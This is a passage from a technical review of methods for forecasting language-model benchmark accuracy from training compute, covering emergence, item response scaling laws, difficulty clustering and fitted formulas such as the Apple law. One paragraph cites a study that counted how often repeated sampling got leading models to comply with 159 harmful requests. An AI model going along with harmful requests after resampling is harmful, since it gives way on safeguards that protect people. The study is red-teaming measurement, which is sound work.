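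In the formula for a single question, d_j is negative if accuracy falls as compute increases. If a benchmark includes such questions, its average curve can even fall. Two questions with the same threshold and opposite steepness average exactly 50% at every level of compute, since σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1.

Wu and Lo think this kind of cancellation explains some real cases of emergence. They sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and plotted their models' scores on each group. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These opposing trends roughly offset each other until scores on the easy questions began their second rise, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed similar patterns to varying degrees.

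The sorting may have produced part of this pattern, because Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the same small models whose trends they then plotted. Suppose the smallest models spread their probability evenly over the options, while somewhat larger ones give more probability to the same options as each other, for reasons unrelated to the correct answers. Questions where the favored option is correct will end up in the easy group, and questions where it is wrong will end up in the hard group. The two groups' curves will then move apart and come together again, even if neither group is harder. Measuring difficulty with a separate set of models would help settle this.

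There is better evidence that larger models really do worse on some questions. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, studied BERT, an early language model that developers fine-tune to classify text. They trained each of five sizes with ten random seeds and fine-tuned each model five times to separate the effect of size from luck. The largest size did worse than the smallest on at least 1–4% of the examples in three datasets, although its overall accuracy was 2–10 points higher. Those examples had wrong or controversial labels more often than usual, but some were labeled correctly.

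Hakim reports a higher figure for recent models. Models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with more than 70 billion on 7.7% of the questions, from 3.9% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU to 11.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On the questions where the small models won, they led by an average of 28 points. However, Hakim used the same scores to select these questions and to measure the lead, so chance errors inflate both the 7.7% and the 28 points.

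When Hakim retested seven of the models and asked for short answers, the gap fell from 44 to 15 points, which suggests that long-winded answers caused many of the large models' mistakes. Some reduction was likely with any new prompt, though, because the selected questions were ones on which the large models had done unusually badly. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) also finds that larger versions of models that process images and text do worse on a minority of tasks, but the versions differ in more than size.

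Accuracy on whole tasks can also fall as training compute grows. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes 11 datasets that show this, collected through a public contest. The suggested causes include models doing an easier distractor task instead of the real one, and repeating memorised text instead of following instructions. Some of these declines reversed when Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested models with five times more training compute. The average score over ten of the tasks fell and then recovered. In a benchmark that mixes such tasks with ordinary ones, the recovery would add a late rise that could not be seen in small models' scores.

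A few erratic questions do not prevent a good forecast of an average. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) notes that performance on a single HumanEval problem sometimes worsens with scale. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on each group from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

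### The same effect in repeated sampling

Averaging also changes the shape of the curve when a model makes many attempts at the same problems. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, then

pass_i@k = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

The failure rate, (1 − p_i)^k, falls exponentially with the number of attempts k. Yet *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the benchmark average often follows a power law, which falls much more slowly:

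−log pass@k ≈ αk^(−b)

A mix of problems can produce this difference. Suppose a model solves every problem with probability 0.5 on each attempt. After ten attempts at each problem, about 0.1% remain unsolved. Now suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is still 0.5. The fraction unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. Reaching 0.1% takes about a thousand. The model solves the easy problems early, leaving mostly those with success probabilities below about 1/k.

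In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that averaging over many problems produces a power law if enough of them have very low success probabilities. Specifically, if the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, then −log pass@k falls as k^(−b) for large k. They also proved the converse under mild assumptions. With b = 0.35, for example, ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate by only 55%.

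That value comes from *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024), which assumes that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Exponents near 0.35 matched the published results for several models on mathematics and coding problems, once the formula included a maximum pass rate. But Levi also got good fits by assuming that repeated attempts resemble one another, so that each new attempt adds less than the one before. So we can't tell from the benchmark curve alone whether a mix of difficulties causes its shape.

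Schaeffer and colleagues checked individual problems using data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and from several leading models on 159 harmful requests, where success meant getting the model to comply. On each problem the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as independent attempts would imply, while the average for most models followed a power law. One version of Llama 3 was an exception, with −log of its average success rate falling faster than any power law. It had complied with every request at least once within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

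Repeated sampling closely parallels training compute. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i per attempt, its pass rate over k attempts is an S-curve in log k that reaches about 63% near k = 1/p_i. The benchmark again averages many S-curves with different thresholds, and the average follows a power law when enough of the thresholds lie at very large k. In *Large Language Monkeys*, curves for models from one family had similar shapes after a shift along the log k axis, as expected if a better model multiplied all the small success probabilities by the same factor.

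Training may also change the mix of easy and hard problems. Krajewski and colleagues found that on HumanEval the power law in k became steeper as training compute increased, which suggests that the share of very hard problems shrinks faster than it would under a simple shift. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies the same effect mathematically in a simple linear model.

### Which fluctuations average out?

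In their 2024 paper on multiple-choice benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts of probability among the wrong answers do not "average out" over many questions the way random fluctuations do. A shift affects accuracy only if it changes whether some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, so positive and negative shifts need not cancel. They say this partly explains why benchmark averages are hard to predict.

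Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the average probability of the wrong answers is not enough to calculate accuracy. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.4, as in their example, on each of 1,000 four-choice questions. On a share h of the questions, one wrong answer has the remaining 0.6, so the model gets them wrong. On the rest, the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, so the model gets them right. Accuracy is therefore 1 − h, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. But if the favoured wrong answer is equally often the first, second or third, the average probability of each is 0.2 whatever the value of h.

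But the benchmark score can be less erratic than the individual questions. Suppose each question independently has a 50% chance of being one where a single wrong answer takes all the remaining probability. Different training runs will then get different questions wrong, but their accuracy will stay near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If h changes smoothly with compute, so does the expected accuracy. The paper measures single questions and does not directly test its argument about benchmark averages.

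Zhong and colleagues found that two BERT models of the same size, trained with different random seeds, disagreed on about 10% of the examples in MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Overall accuracy, however, had a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Independent fluctuations on the roughly 9,800 examples would give about 0.2 points, so the changes averaged out almost completely. These models were fine-tuned to choose among three fixed labels, and a language model that compares the probabilities of different texts could behave differently.

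Averaging removes less of the fluctuations that affect many questions at once. For example, if a training run leaves a model with a preference for the letter A, that preference can change its answers to hundreds of questions. Suppose random differences between runs give each question's score a variance of 0.05, about the level in the MNLI data. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard deviation of accuracy is 0.7 percentage points. With a correlation of just 0.01 between questions, it is 2.3 points, and adding more questions of the same kind cannot bring it below 2.2.

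Adding more questions also leaves the underlying curve unchanged if the mix of questions stays the same. In the two-group example, a benchmark with a million questions would still level off near 50% at 10²² FLOPs and start rising again later. The small models' scores would be more precise, but a logistic curve fitted to them would still predict about 96% at 10²³ FLOPs.

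## Do models of individual questions predict the benchmark better?

A benchmark average doesn't show which questions the models got right. One alternative is to fit curves to the questions themselves and add up the predictions. Truong and colleagues fit a curve to every question, Xu and colleagues fit one to each cluster of similar questions, and Wu and Lo fit one to the easy questions and another to the hard ones.

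### Item response scaling laws

In the item response formula, P_j(C) = σ(d_j(a log C + b − z_j)), each question has a difficulty z_j and a steepness d_j, which psychometricians call discrimination. Truong and colleagues estimate these first, from existing models' answers to every question. This step is called calibration. A new model then has to answer only a few questions, because its ability is the only unknown. An adaptive procedure re-estimates that ability after each answer and picks the next question by its information:

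I_j = d_j² P_j(1 − P_j)

The most informative question is a steep one that the model has about a 50% chance of getting right. To forecast a larger model's accuracy, Truong and colleagues fit a straight line to the abilities of small models against log compute, extend it to the larger model's compute, and average the predicted P_j over all the questions.

A right or wrong answer carries little information, so they also fit the curves to probabilities, using a beta distribution to describe the scatter. In a simulation, probabilities from two models were enough to recover the difficulties almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 models. The simulated data followed the formula exactly and had very little noise, so the advantage on real data is probably smaller. For the real benchmarks, they used the probability of the correct answer's text, adjusted for its length,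 without taking the wrong answers into account.

Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints of the DataDecide models, which have up to 1 billion parameters, and 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They calibrated the questions on models trained on five randomly chosen data mixtures. They then estimated the abilities of models trained on the other 20 mixtures with 50 questions per benchmark, about 1.3% of the total. The straight-line relationship between ability and log compute roughly held on all ten benchmarks.

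The main test used smaller models to rank those 20 mixtures by their accuracy at 1 billion parameters. The score was the share of the 190 pairs of mixtures ranked in the right order. The strongest alternative was a two-stage fit, which predicted loss from compute and then the same answer probability from loss. The item response method tied with it on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, while still avoiding most of the evaluation work. It did better on CommonsenseQA, PIQA, OpenBookQA and SocialIQA. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the item response method found no useful trend.

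Truong and colleagues attribute those failures to questions that are too alike. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. But similar difficulty alone should not be a problem. If every question had the same difficulty and the models' abilities were close to it, P_j(1 − P_j) would be near its maximum for all of them. Information could then be low only if steepness were low, meaning that the answer probabilities barely respond to ability. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the measure may be partly responsible, because the answers are long and averaging over many characters could make different questions look alike.

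HellaSwag accuracy can be predicted in some settings. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on DataDecide runs to forecast accuracy over the last 80% of a training run from the accuracies in the first 20% and the probabilities the model being trained gave to ordinary text. The network's mean error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 1.5 on WinoGrande. On BoolQ, all seven methods they compared had errors of at least five points. Forecasting the rest of a run is easier than predicting the accuracy of a larger model, but the result suggests that noise alone doesn't explain the failure on HellaSwag.

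Ranking data mixtures is also a different task from forecasting a large model's accuracy. A method that overestimated every mixture's accuracy by ten points would still rank them perfectly. The version that uses answer probabilities predicts an average probability rather than accuracy. The five calibration mixtures appear to include models with 1 billion parameters, so the question difficulties already reflect models as large as the targets. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs difficulties calibrated in advance, whereas an ordinary scaling law can extend to untried compute levels.

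In a second experiment, which dealt more directly with hard questions, Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, estimated every model's ability from the easy half, and predicted its scores on the hard half. The predicted curves were close to the real ones. The same approach worked when predicting ARC-Challenge scores from ARC-Easy, where the two sets of abilities had a correlation of 0.99. However, the predictions again used the calibrated difficulties of the hard questions. The experiment therefore shows that one ability can describe both halves, but it doesn't show that results on easy questions can predict when models will solve hard ones.

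*CurveShift* (2026) found a case where a single ability score per agent did not fully predict results. The study estimated the ability of AI agents from easy and medium tasks, then checked their results on hard ones. Newer agents did better on the hard tasks than their scores predicted, by about 0.40 on the log-odds scale, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 60%. The gap would vanish if success rose about a fifth more steeply with ability on hard tasks than on the others, but the study estimated that it rose less steeply.

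Truong and colleagues also applied their method to repeated sampling, with 12 models, 120 questions and up to 2,500 attempts at each question. The method estimated the pass@k curve from 50 attempts per question, and was more accurate than the usual calculation for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. But they left out questions with extremely low success rates, and those questions determine how the curve behaves at large k.

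### Clustering by difficulty

Xu and colleagues took on the harder task of predicting the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model from eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters. By their figures, the target used about 27 times as much compute as the largest of the eight. Their method has four stages.

Xu and colleagues describe each question by a list of pass rates, one for each small model in order of size. They average the rates over three neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise. They remove questions that no small model solved, then use a clustering algorithm to group questions with similar lists. The algorithm limits how wide a cluster can be and requires at least ten questions in each. Questions that fit no cluster count as outliers, which make up 4% of MMLU-Pro but 34% of BBH.

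To choose which clusters to extrapolate, they fit the formula from the previous section, g + (1 − g) exp(−aC^(−b) − c), to each cluster and keep those with a above 1, b above 0.1 and c between 0 and 1. The limits on a and b exclude clusters that barely improve with compute, and the limit on c excludes those whose curve levels off at a low value. The remaining clusters contain 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, 77% of those in MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) and 53% of those in BBH.

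Extending the fitted curves gives a predicted accuracy for the target model on each of these clusters. The average of these predictions, weighted by the number of questions in each cluster, is the model's predicted accuracy on the predictable subset.

A smooth curve converts accuracy on the predictable subset to accuracy on the whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues fit this curve to the small models and require it to map 0% to 0% and 100% to 100%. They also include an existing model, Qwen2-72B, as a data point, which they call an anchor.

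They compared the method with several others on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reading and reasoning. Errors are in percentage points:

| Method | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| All four stages, with Qwen2-72B as an anchor | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| Clusters from a simpler algorithm, averaged without the fourth stage | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| All four stages, without the anchor | 2.65 | 4.98 |
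| One exponential formula for the whole benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Formula fitted to average pass rates | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Power law with several segments | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Training loss first, then accuracy | 5.29 | 9.39 |

The method's headline error is half that of its best rival, but this depends on an anchor, the results from another developer's 72-billion-parameter model. Without the anchor, its lead over a single exponential formula shrinks to less than half a point, which is weak evidence with only one target model and eight benchmarks. The simpler clusters, which needed no anchor, did slightly better than the method did without one. When Xu and colleagues gave the same anchor to the exponential formula, its mean error barely changed, at 3.08 points, so having more data doesn't fully explain the gain. Accuracy rises differently in models from different developers, but the relationship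 between one part of a benchmark and the whole seems to be more stable.

The appendix describes nine pass rates per question, although only eight models are below the target. This is probably a slip, because Xu and colleagues state that they kept the target's results out of the clustering. If the ninth pass rate did come from the target, the reported errors would be too low.

The method was also less accurate outside its original setting. Xu and colleagues reused the clusters for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The mean error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the exponential formula, but the largest error was 8.1. For the original 70-billion-parameter model after further training on high-quality data, the mean error was 2.2 points. They did not test multiple-choice questions scored by comparing the options' probabilities, because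 their formula relies on a link between the loss on an answer and the pass rate, and this kind of scoring breaks that link.

### The questions left out

Leaving out erratic questions makes accuracy on the rest easier to predict, but the developer still wants the score on the whole benchmark. Suppose the predictable subset contains 77% of the questions, as on MATH, and the forecast accuracy on it is 60%. Accuracy on the whole benchmark could then be anywhere from 46% to 69%, depending on the other questions. Xu and colleagues estimate it by assuming that it is a fixed function of accuracy on the subset.

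The two-group benchmark from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. Small models solve almost none of the hard half, so the predictable subset is the easy half. At 10²¹ FLOPs, accuracy is 88% on the subset and 44% overall. The conversion curve must go from that point to 100% on both. If it is a straight line, it predicts 92% overall accuracy for a model trained with 10²² FLOPs, which scores 98% on the subset. The model's actual overall accuracy is 50%.

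An anchor could correct the error, because a large model that scored 98% on the easy half and 50% overall would lower the curve. This works only if the anchor and the target are about equally good at the questions left out. On MATH, where many of those questions had pass rates near zero, the anchor cut the error from 4.0 points to 0.8. The anchor, Qwen2-72B, scored 53% on the benchmark and the target scored 48%, so the anchor was close to the score being predicted. A developer training a model well beyond any existing one would have no such anchor.

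Some of the questions left out may never become solvable. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve missed the same 107. A newer model checked the answer keys and flagged 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. If those 65 can't be solved, a conversion curve that ends at 100% is about two points too high near the top. Later models could still solve the other 42, which would produce a late rise in accuracy.

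### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo try to forecast the rise in an emergent curve from its flat part. They argue that the curve is flat there because a U-shaped trend on hard questions offsets the opposite trend on easy ones. Following Wei and colleagues, they attribute the U-shape to an easier distractor task that medium-sized models are good enough to do, but that only large models correctly ignore.

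Average accuracy can follow a U-shape as model size increases because the share of training runs that learn the task changes, even if a typical model doesn't get worse and then recover. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports this pattern in many small models trained on a counting task with different random seeds. The successful runs could still improve with size.

Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the level of compute where accuracy begins to rise. They split the questions into an easy and a hard group and fit a polynomial to their variant of the Brier score for each group. They then extend both curves, average them and convert the result to accuracy.

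Here is an imaginary example with two groups of equal size and four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on easy questions | 30 | 38 | 38 | 36 |
| Score on hard questions | 20 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The average contains no sign of a coming rise. Extending the two groups' curves to a model with a hundred times the compute of model 4 gives a predicted average of 43 with a cubic for the easy questions and a quadratic for the hard ones, and 7 with the polynomials swapped. If both groups get the same kind of polynomial, the prediction is 25, the same as without grouping.

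The last result holds because fitting a polynomial by least squares is a linear operation, so the average of two fits of the same degree always equals the fit to the averaged data. Splitting the questions therefore helps only if the forecaster gives the groups different formulas or converts their scores to accuracy separately. A higher degree for the easy questions makes sense if their scores will rise, fall and rise again, but the forecast is supposed to predict that last rise. In Wu and Lo's own checks, the results are sensitive to the degree.

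Wu and Lo also chose the starting point of the rise by hand, when they already had the larger models' scores. A forecaster without those scores might not see that the easy questions' decline was slowing, and the fitted curve could then go in the wrong direction. Wu and Lo did not find the pattern on ARC or HellaSwag, and the hard questions' U-shape fades with plain accuracy instead of their variant of the Brier score. That weakens their explanation of the plateau, because the plateau is in accuracy.

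### Does the order of difficulty hold?

All three methods need records of earlier models' answers to the same questions, so none can forecast accuracy on a new benchmark until many models of varying ability have been tested on it. The variation matters because if every model gets a question wrong, raising the question's estimated difficulty always improves an item response model's fit, and the estimate has no upper limit.

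To deal with this, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated question difficulties for most of their 25 benchmarks using twelve models of widely varying ability, with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They found that some benchmarks have no questions across large ranges of difficulty. A model can improve within such a gap without any change in its score. But a developer with only small models cannot place the hardest questions on the scale or see the gaps between them.

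The methods also rely on questions keeping roughly the same order of difficulty from one model to the next. *RankLLM* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. Across 30 models and 35,550 questions, failures by a single model family accounted for more than 90% of a question's estimated difficulty in only 0.69% of cases. Such extreme cases were therefore rare, but the 90% threshold is too high to rule out smaller differences between families.

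Other results are less encouraging. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven models on 58 word puzzles and found an average rank correlation of only 0.46 between their scores. Small and large Qwen models agreed only modestly on which puzzles were hard. Each correlation is imprecise because there were so few puzzles, but a forecast would be less accurate if the order of difficulty changed between small and large models.

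Changing the test conditions can also change the order of difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with their English originals. On average, 32% of the MMLU questions and 48% of those in MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty. For Swahili, the share on MMLU was 69%, so difficulties calibrated in English would be a poor basis for forecasting Swahili scores.

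Training data may matter for the same reason. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) suggests that a question may be difficult because a model has seen little similar text, but does not test this hypothesis. If it is right, a new data mixture could make some questions easier and others harder, even if compute stayed the same. Truong and colleagues' calibration on models trained on five mixtures also worked well for models trained on the other 20, but all of these models had the same design and at most 1 billion parameters.

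## Which formulas have been fitted directly from compute to accuracy?

In a direct fit, the forecaster fits a formula for accuracy as a function of training compute to a model ladder, then extends it to the larger model. This requires only total scores, whereas forecasts built from individual questions require records of how earlier models answered each one.

### Power laws

The loss scaling law suggests an obvious candidate, a power law with a ceiling:

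Q = U − b/C^c

Here U is the accuracy that a model would approach with unlimited compute, and b and c are positive constants. If U is 100%, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. The curve is steepest at the start and keeps flattening when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The formula gives negative accuracies at low compute.

Over a short range this may not matter. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) fits a curve of this kind to the average accuracy of 17 checkpoints from one training run, the last trained on 17 times as many tokens as the first. It then extends the curve by a factor of only 1.4.

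Over longer ranges of compute, a power law with a ceiling has the wrong shape for many benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag curves upwards at low compute and levels off at high compute, but this formula can only level off. A rising power law, Q = aC^c, only curves upwards against log compute, and it eventually passes 100%.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proved that three common power laws have no inflection point, the place where a curve switches from speeding up to slowing down. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) repeats the objection and notes that many real curves start out flat. But the proof applies to a linear compute axis, and benchmark accuracy is usually plotted on a logarithmic one, where one of the three formulas can have an inflection point.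 In that formula, 1 − Q = b(C + d)^(−c), accuracy Q barely changes while compute C is far below d, and the error 1 − Q falls as a power law once C is far above d.

### Logistic curves

A more common remedy is a logistic curve in log compute:

Q = L + (U − L) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

L and U are the lower and upper limits, C_mid is the compute at which accuracy is halfway between them, and B sets the steepness. This is the item response curve again, which suits a benchmark whose difficulties have a bell-shaped spread. The curve is symmetric, so accuracy rises from the lower limit in the same way as it approaches the upper one.

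Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, applied this formula to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The measured scores closely followed the extended curve. They preferred the logistic to a power law because the logistic fits were more stable, although they still had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

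This was an easier task than forecasting a larger model from a ladder. The curve described one model during one run, the extrapolation was only twofold, and the 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a logistic and a straight line in log compute both fit the observed scores well, but only the logistic levels off. *EdgeBench* (2026) distinguished the two more clearly, using AI agents' average score on 134 tasks as the agents spent more time on them. The logistic fit better than other S-curves with three constants, and much better than a straight line. Its fit improved steadily as the average included more tasks. The logistic has variants, such as the one with an extra floor in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026).

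### The broken neural scaling law

Caballero and colleagues join several power laws into one smooth curve. With a single join, or break, the formula for accuracy is

Q = a + bC^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

It has six constants:

- a is the limit at very high compute, as long as c₀ + c₁ is positive.
- b sets the size of the gap between accuracy and a.
- c₀ is the exponent at which that gap shrinks before the break.
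- c₁ is the change in the exponent, so the gap shrinks as C^(−(c₀ + c₁)) after the break.
- d is the compute at which the break occurs.
- f is its width, with small values giving a sharp corner.

If accuracy starts flat at the chance level, c₀ is 0 and a + b equals chance. Each additional break multiplies the formula by another bracket of the same form and adds three constants.

The logistic is a special case of the broken law, with c₀ = 0 and c₁f = 1. Unlike a logistic, the broken law can describe accuracy that falls before it rises. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that it can fit any smooth curve if given enough breaks, so a close fit is not evidence for it.

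In extrapolation tests against four simpler formulas, the broken law was the most accurate on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image classification tasks. The next best formulas were most accurate on 10% and 14%, respectively. However, the language tasks included ordinary losses as well as benchmark scores, and the image tasks varied the amount of training data instead of compute. Like the simpler formulas, the broken law cannot predict a late rise in accuracy far beyond the ladder of training runs used to fit it.

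### The Apple law

Krajewski and colleagues, who did their study at Apple, propose a formula with only two constants:

−log Q = A/C^α

The logarithm is natural, and for multiple-choice benchmarks Q is normalised accuracy. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log Q) = log A − α log C. This is a straight line in log C, so ordinary least squares can estimate A and α.

The Apple law can be rewritten as Q = exp(−A/C^α), which is an S-curve in log compute that runs from 0 to 1. It is steepest where A/C^α = 1, at an accuracy of 1/e, or about 37%, whereas a logistic with the same limits is steepest at 50%. Near the top of the curve, A/C^α is small, and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x for small x, so 1 − Q ≈ A/C^α and the error rate falls as a power law in compute. At the lower end, accuracy approaches zero faster than any power law as compute decreases.

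Suppose normalised accuracy, Q, is 20% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 40% at 10²¹. Under the Apple law, −log Q falls from 1.609 to 0.916, a factor of 0.569 per tenfold increase in compute, so α is 0.245. At 10²³ FLOPs, −log Q is then 0.916 × 0.569² = 0.297, and accuracy is e^(−0.297), or 74%. Under a logistic, the odds Q/(1 − Q) rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67 per tenfold increase. At 10²³ FLOPs the odds are then 4.74, or an accuracy of 83%.

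Here are the same two points extended in both directions, with a power law whose ceiling is 100% for comparison. All scores are normalised accuracies in percent:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Power law | Apple law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | −42.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 10¹⁹ | −6.7 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 10²⁰ | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10²¹ | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10²² | 55.0 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| 10²³ | 66.3 | 74.3 | 82.6 |
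| 10²⁴ | 74.7 | 84.4 | 92.7 |
| 10²⁶ | 85.8 | 94.7 | 98.9 |

On a benchmark with four options, the Apple law predicts an ordinary accuracy of 81% at 10²³ FLOPs, and the logistic predicts 87%. The Apple law also predicts that reaching a normalised accuracy of 95% takes about 50 times as much compute as the logistic predicts.

### How well the Apple law extrapolates

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. The training data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. For the main test, they used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated the constants from models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then predicted the accuracy on twelve benchmarks of larger models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

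The fit excluded models that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because random variation in such low scores has a large effect on the fitted line. Raising normalised accuracy Q from 1% to 3% changes log(−log Q) by 0.27, while raising it from 50% to 52% changes it by only 0.06. The formula is undefined for scores at or below chance. Excluding low scores may make the fitted line slightly too flat, because near the cutoff it keeps models that scored high by luck and drops those that scored low by luck.

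The table gives the mean absolute error on the larger models, in percentage points. The last column is for a version of the Apple law with a third constant, a ceiling that can be below 100%.

| Benchmark | Apple law | Broken law | Apple law with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
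| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The Apple law and the broken law each did better on six benchmarks, though the broken law's lead on SciQ was only 0.06 points. Their median errors are almost the same, at 1.7 and 1.6 points. The Apple law has the lower average because its errors were smaller on ARC-Easy and GSM8K, where the broken law's were largest. The averages of 1.5 and 2.0 points mentioned earlier come from a separate comparison in the paper, which also includes two-stage fits.

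The broken law sometimes missed badly, perhaps because there was no data from beyond the break. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to all their models, the estimated break lay beyond the largest model on every benchmark. On GSM8K, the estimated upper limit on accuracy was 152%.

GSM8K was the hardest benchmark for both formulas, probably because accuracy was still rising quickly where the fitting data ended. The appendix's columns for A and α appear to contain e^(−α) and log A instead. If so, α ranges from 0.13 on WebQS to 0.37 on GSM8K. The curve is steepest near 10²⁰ FLOPs on ARC-Easy and 2 × 10²⁰ on HellaSwag. Both points are well inside the fitting range, which is why a plain power law cannot fit those two benchmarks. On GSM8K, the curve is steepest near 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, just below the cutoff.

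With these constants, the fitted curve rises by about 23 points on GSM8K between the cutoff and the largest model, but only about 6 on ARC-Easy and 3 on SciQ. Relative to these rises, an error of 5.6 points on GSM8K is no worse than an error of 1.9 on ARC-Easy.

The average errors also include some very short extrapolations. The appendix lists ten larger models with about 20 tokens per parameter, and four of them used less than twice the cutoff compute. Krajewski and colleagues repeated the test with other cutoffs and found that the Apple law was usually more stable than the broken law, though not on every benchmark. Forecasts became unreliable when the cutoff fell below a level that depended on the benchmark.

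They did not test a logistic in training compute, the most natural alternative with two constants. The study would have had difficulty telling the two formulas apart. In the example above, at 6.7 times the compute of the larger model, the Apple law predicts 56% and the logistic 60%. That gap is about the size of the errors on several benchmarks, and it would probably be smaller if the curves were fitted to many models instead of two.

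### Model size and training tokens

To predict accuracy at other ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues borrow the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law, without the constant term:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This formula was fitted and tested on models with five different ratios, from about 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. The test set contained all models above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and all models with the highest ratio. The mean error was 0.9 points on the fitting data and 1.8 points on the test set.

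On ARC-Easy, the fitted constants are A = 1,533, α = 0.375, B = 2,923 and β = 0.381. The formula predicts 73% accuracy for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. It predicts 69% for a model that uses the same compute but has 2.5 billion parameters and is trained on 396 billion tokens.

In their 2025 study of pass rates, Schaeffer and colleagues had already used a similar formula with a constant term. They proved that if a developer always splits compute in the best way between parameters and tokens, the formula reduces to a power law in compute with exponent

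α_C = 1 / (1/α + 1/β)

The ARC-Easy constants give 0.189, close to the 0.184 that Krajewski and colleagues found by fitting compute directly. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the formula with parameters and tokens fit existing models more closely than the one with compute, but was not clearly better at predicting the largest model.

### Ceilings below 100%

The Apple law assumes that accuracy approaches 100%. Wrong or ambiguous labels can make this impossible, so Krajewski and colleagues also tried

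−log Q = A/C^α + E

The accuracy ceiling is e^(−E). The best fit put the ceiling at 100% on seven of the twelve benchmarks, 90% on PIQA, 91% on HellaSwag and 95% on LAMBADA. The paper considers the three estimates below 100% meaningful, but rejects those of 78% on WinoGrande and 51% on WebQS as unlikely because the models used for the fit were still far from a perfect score.

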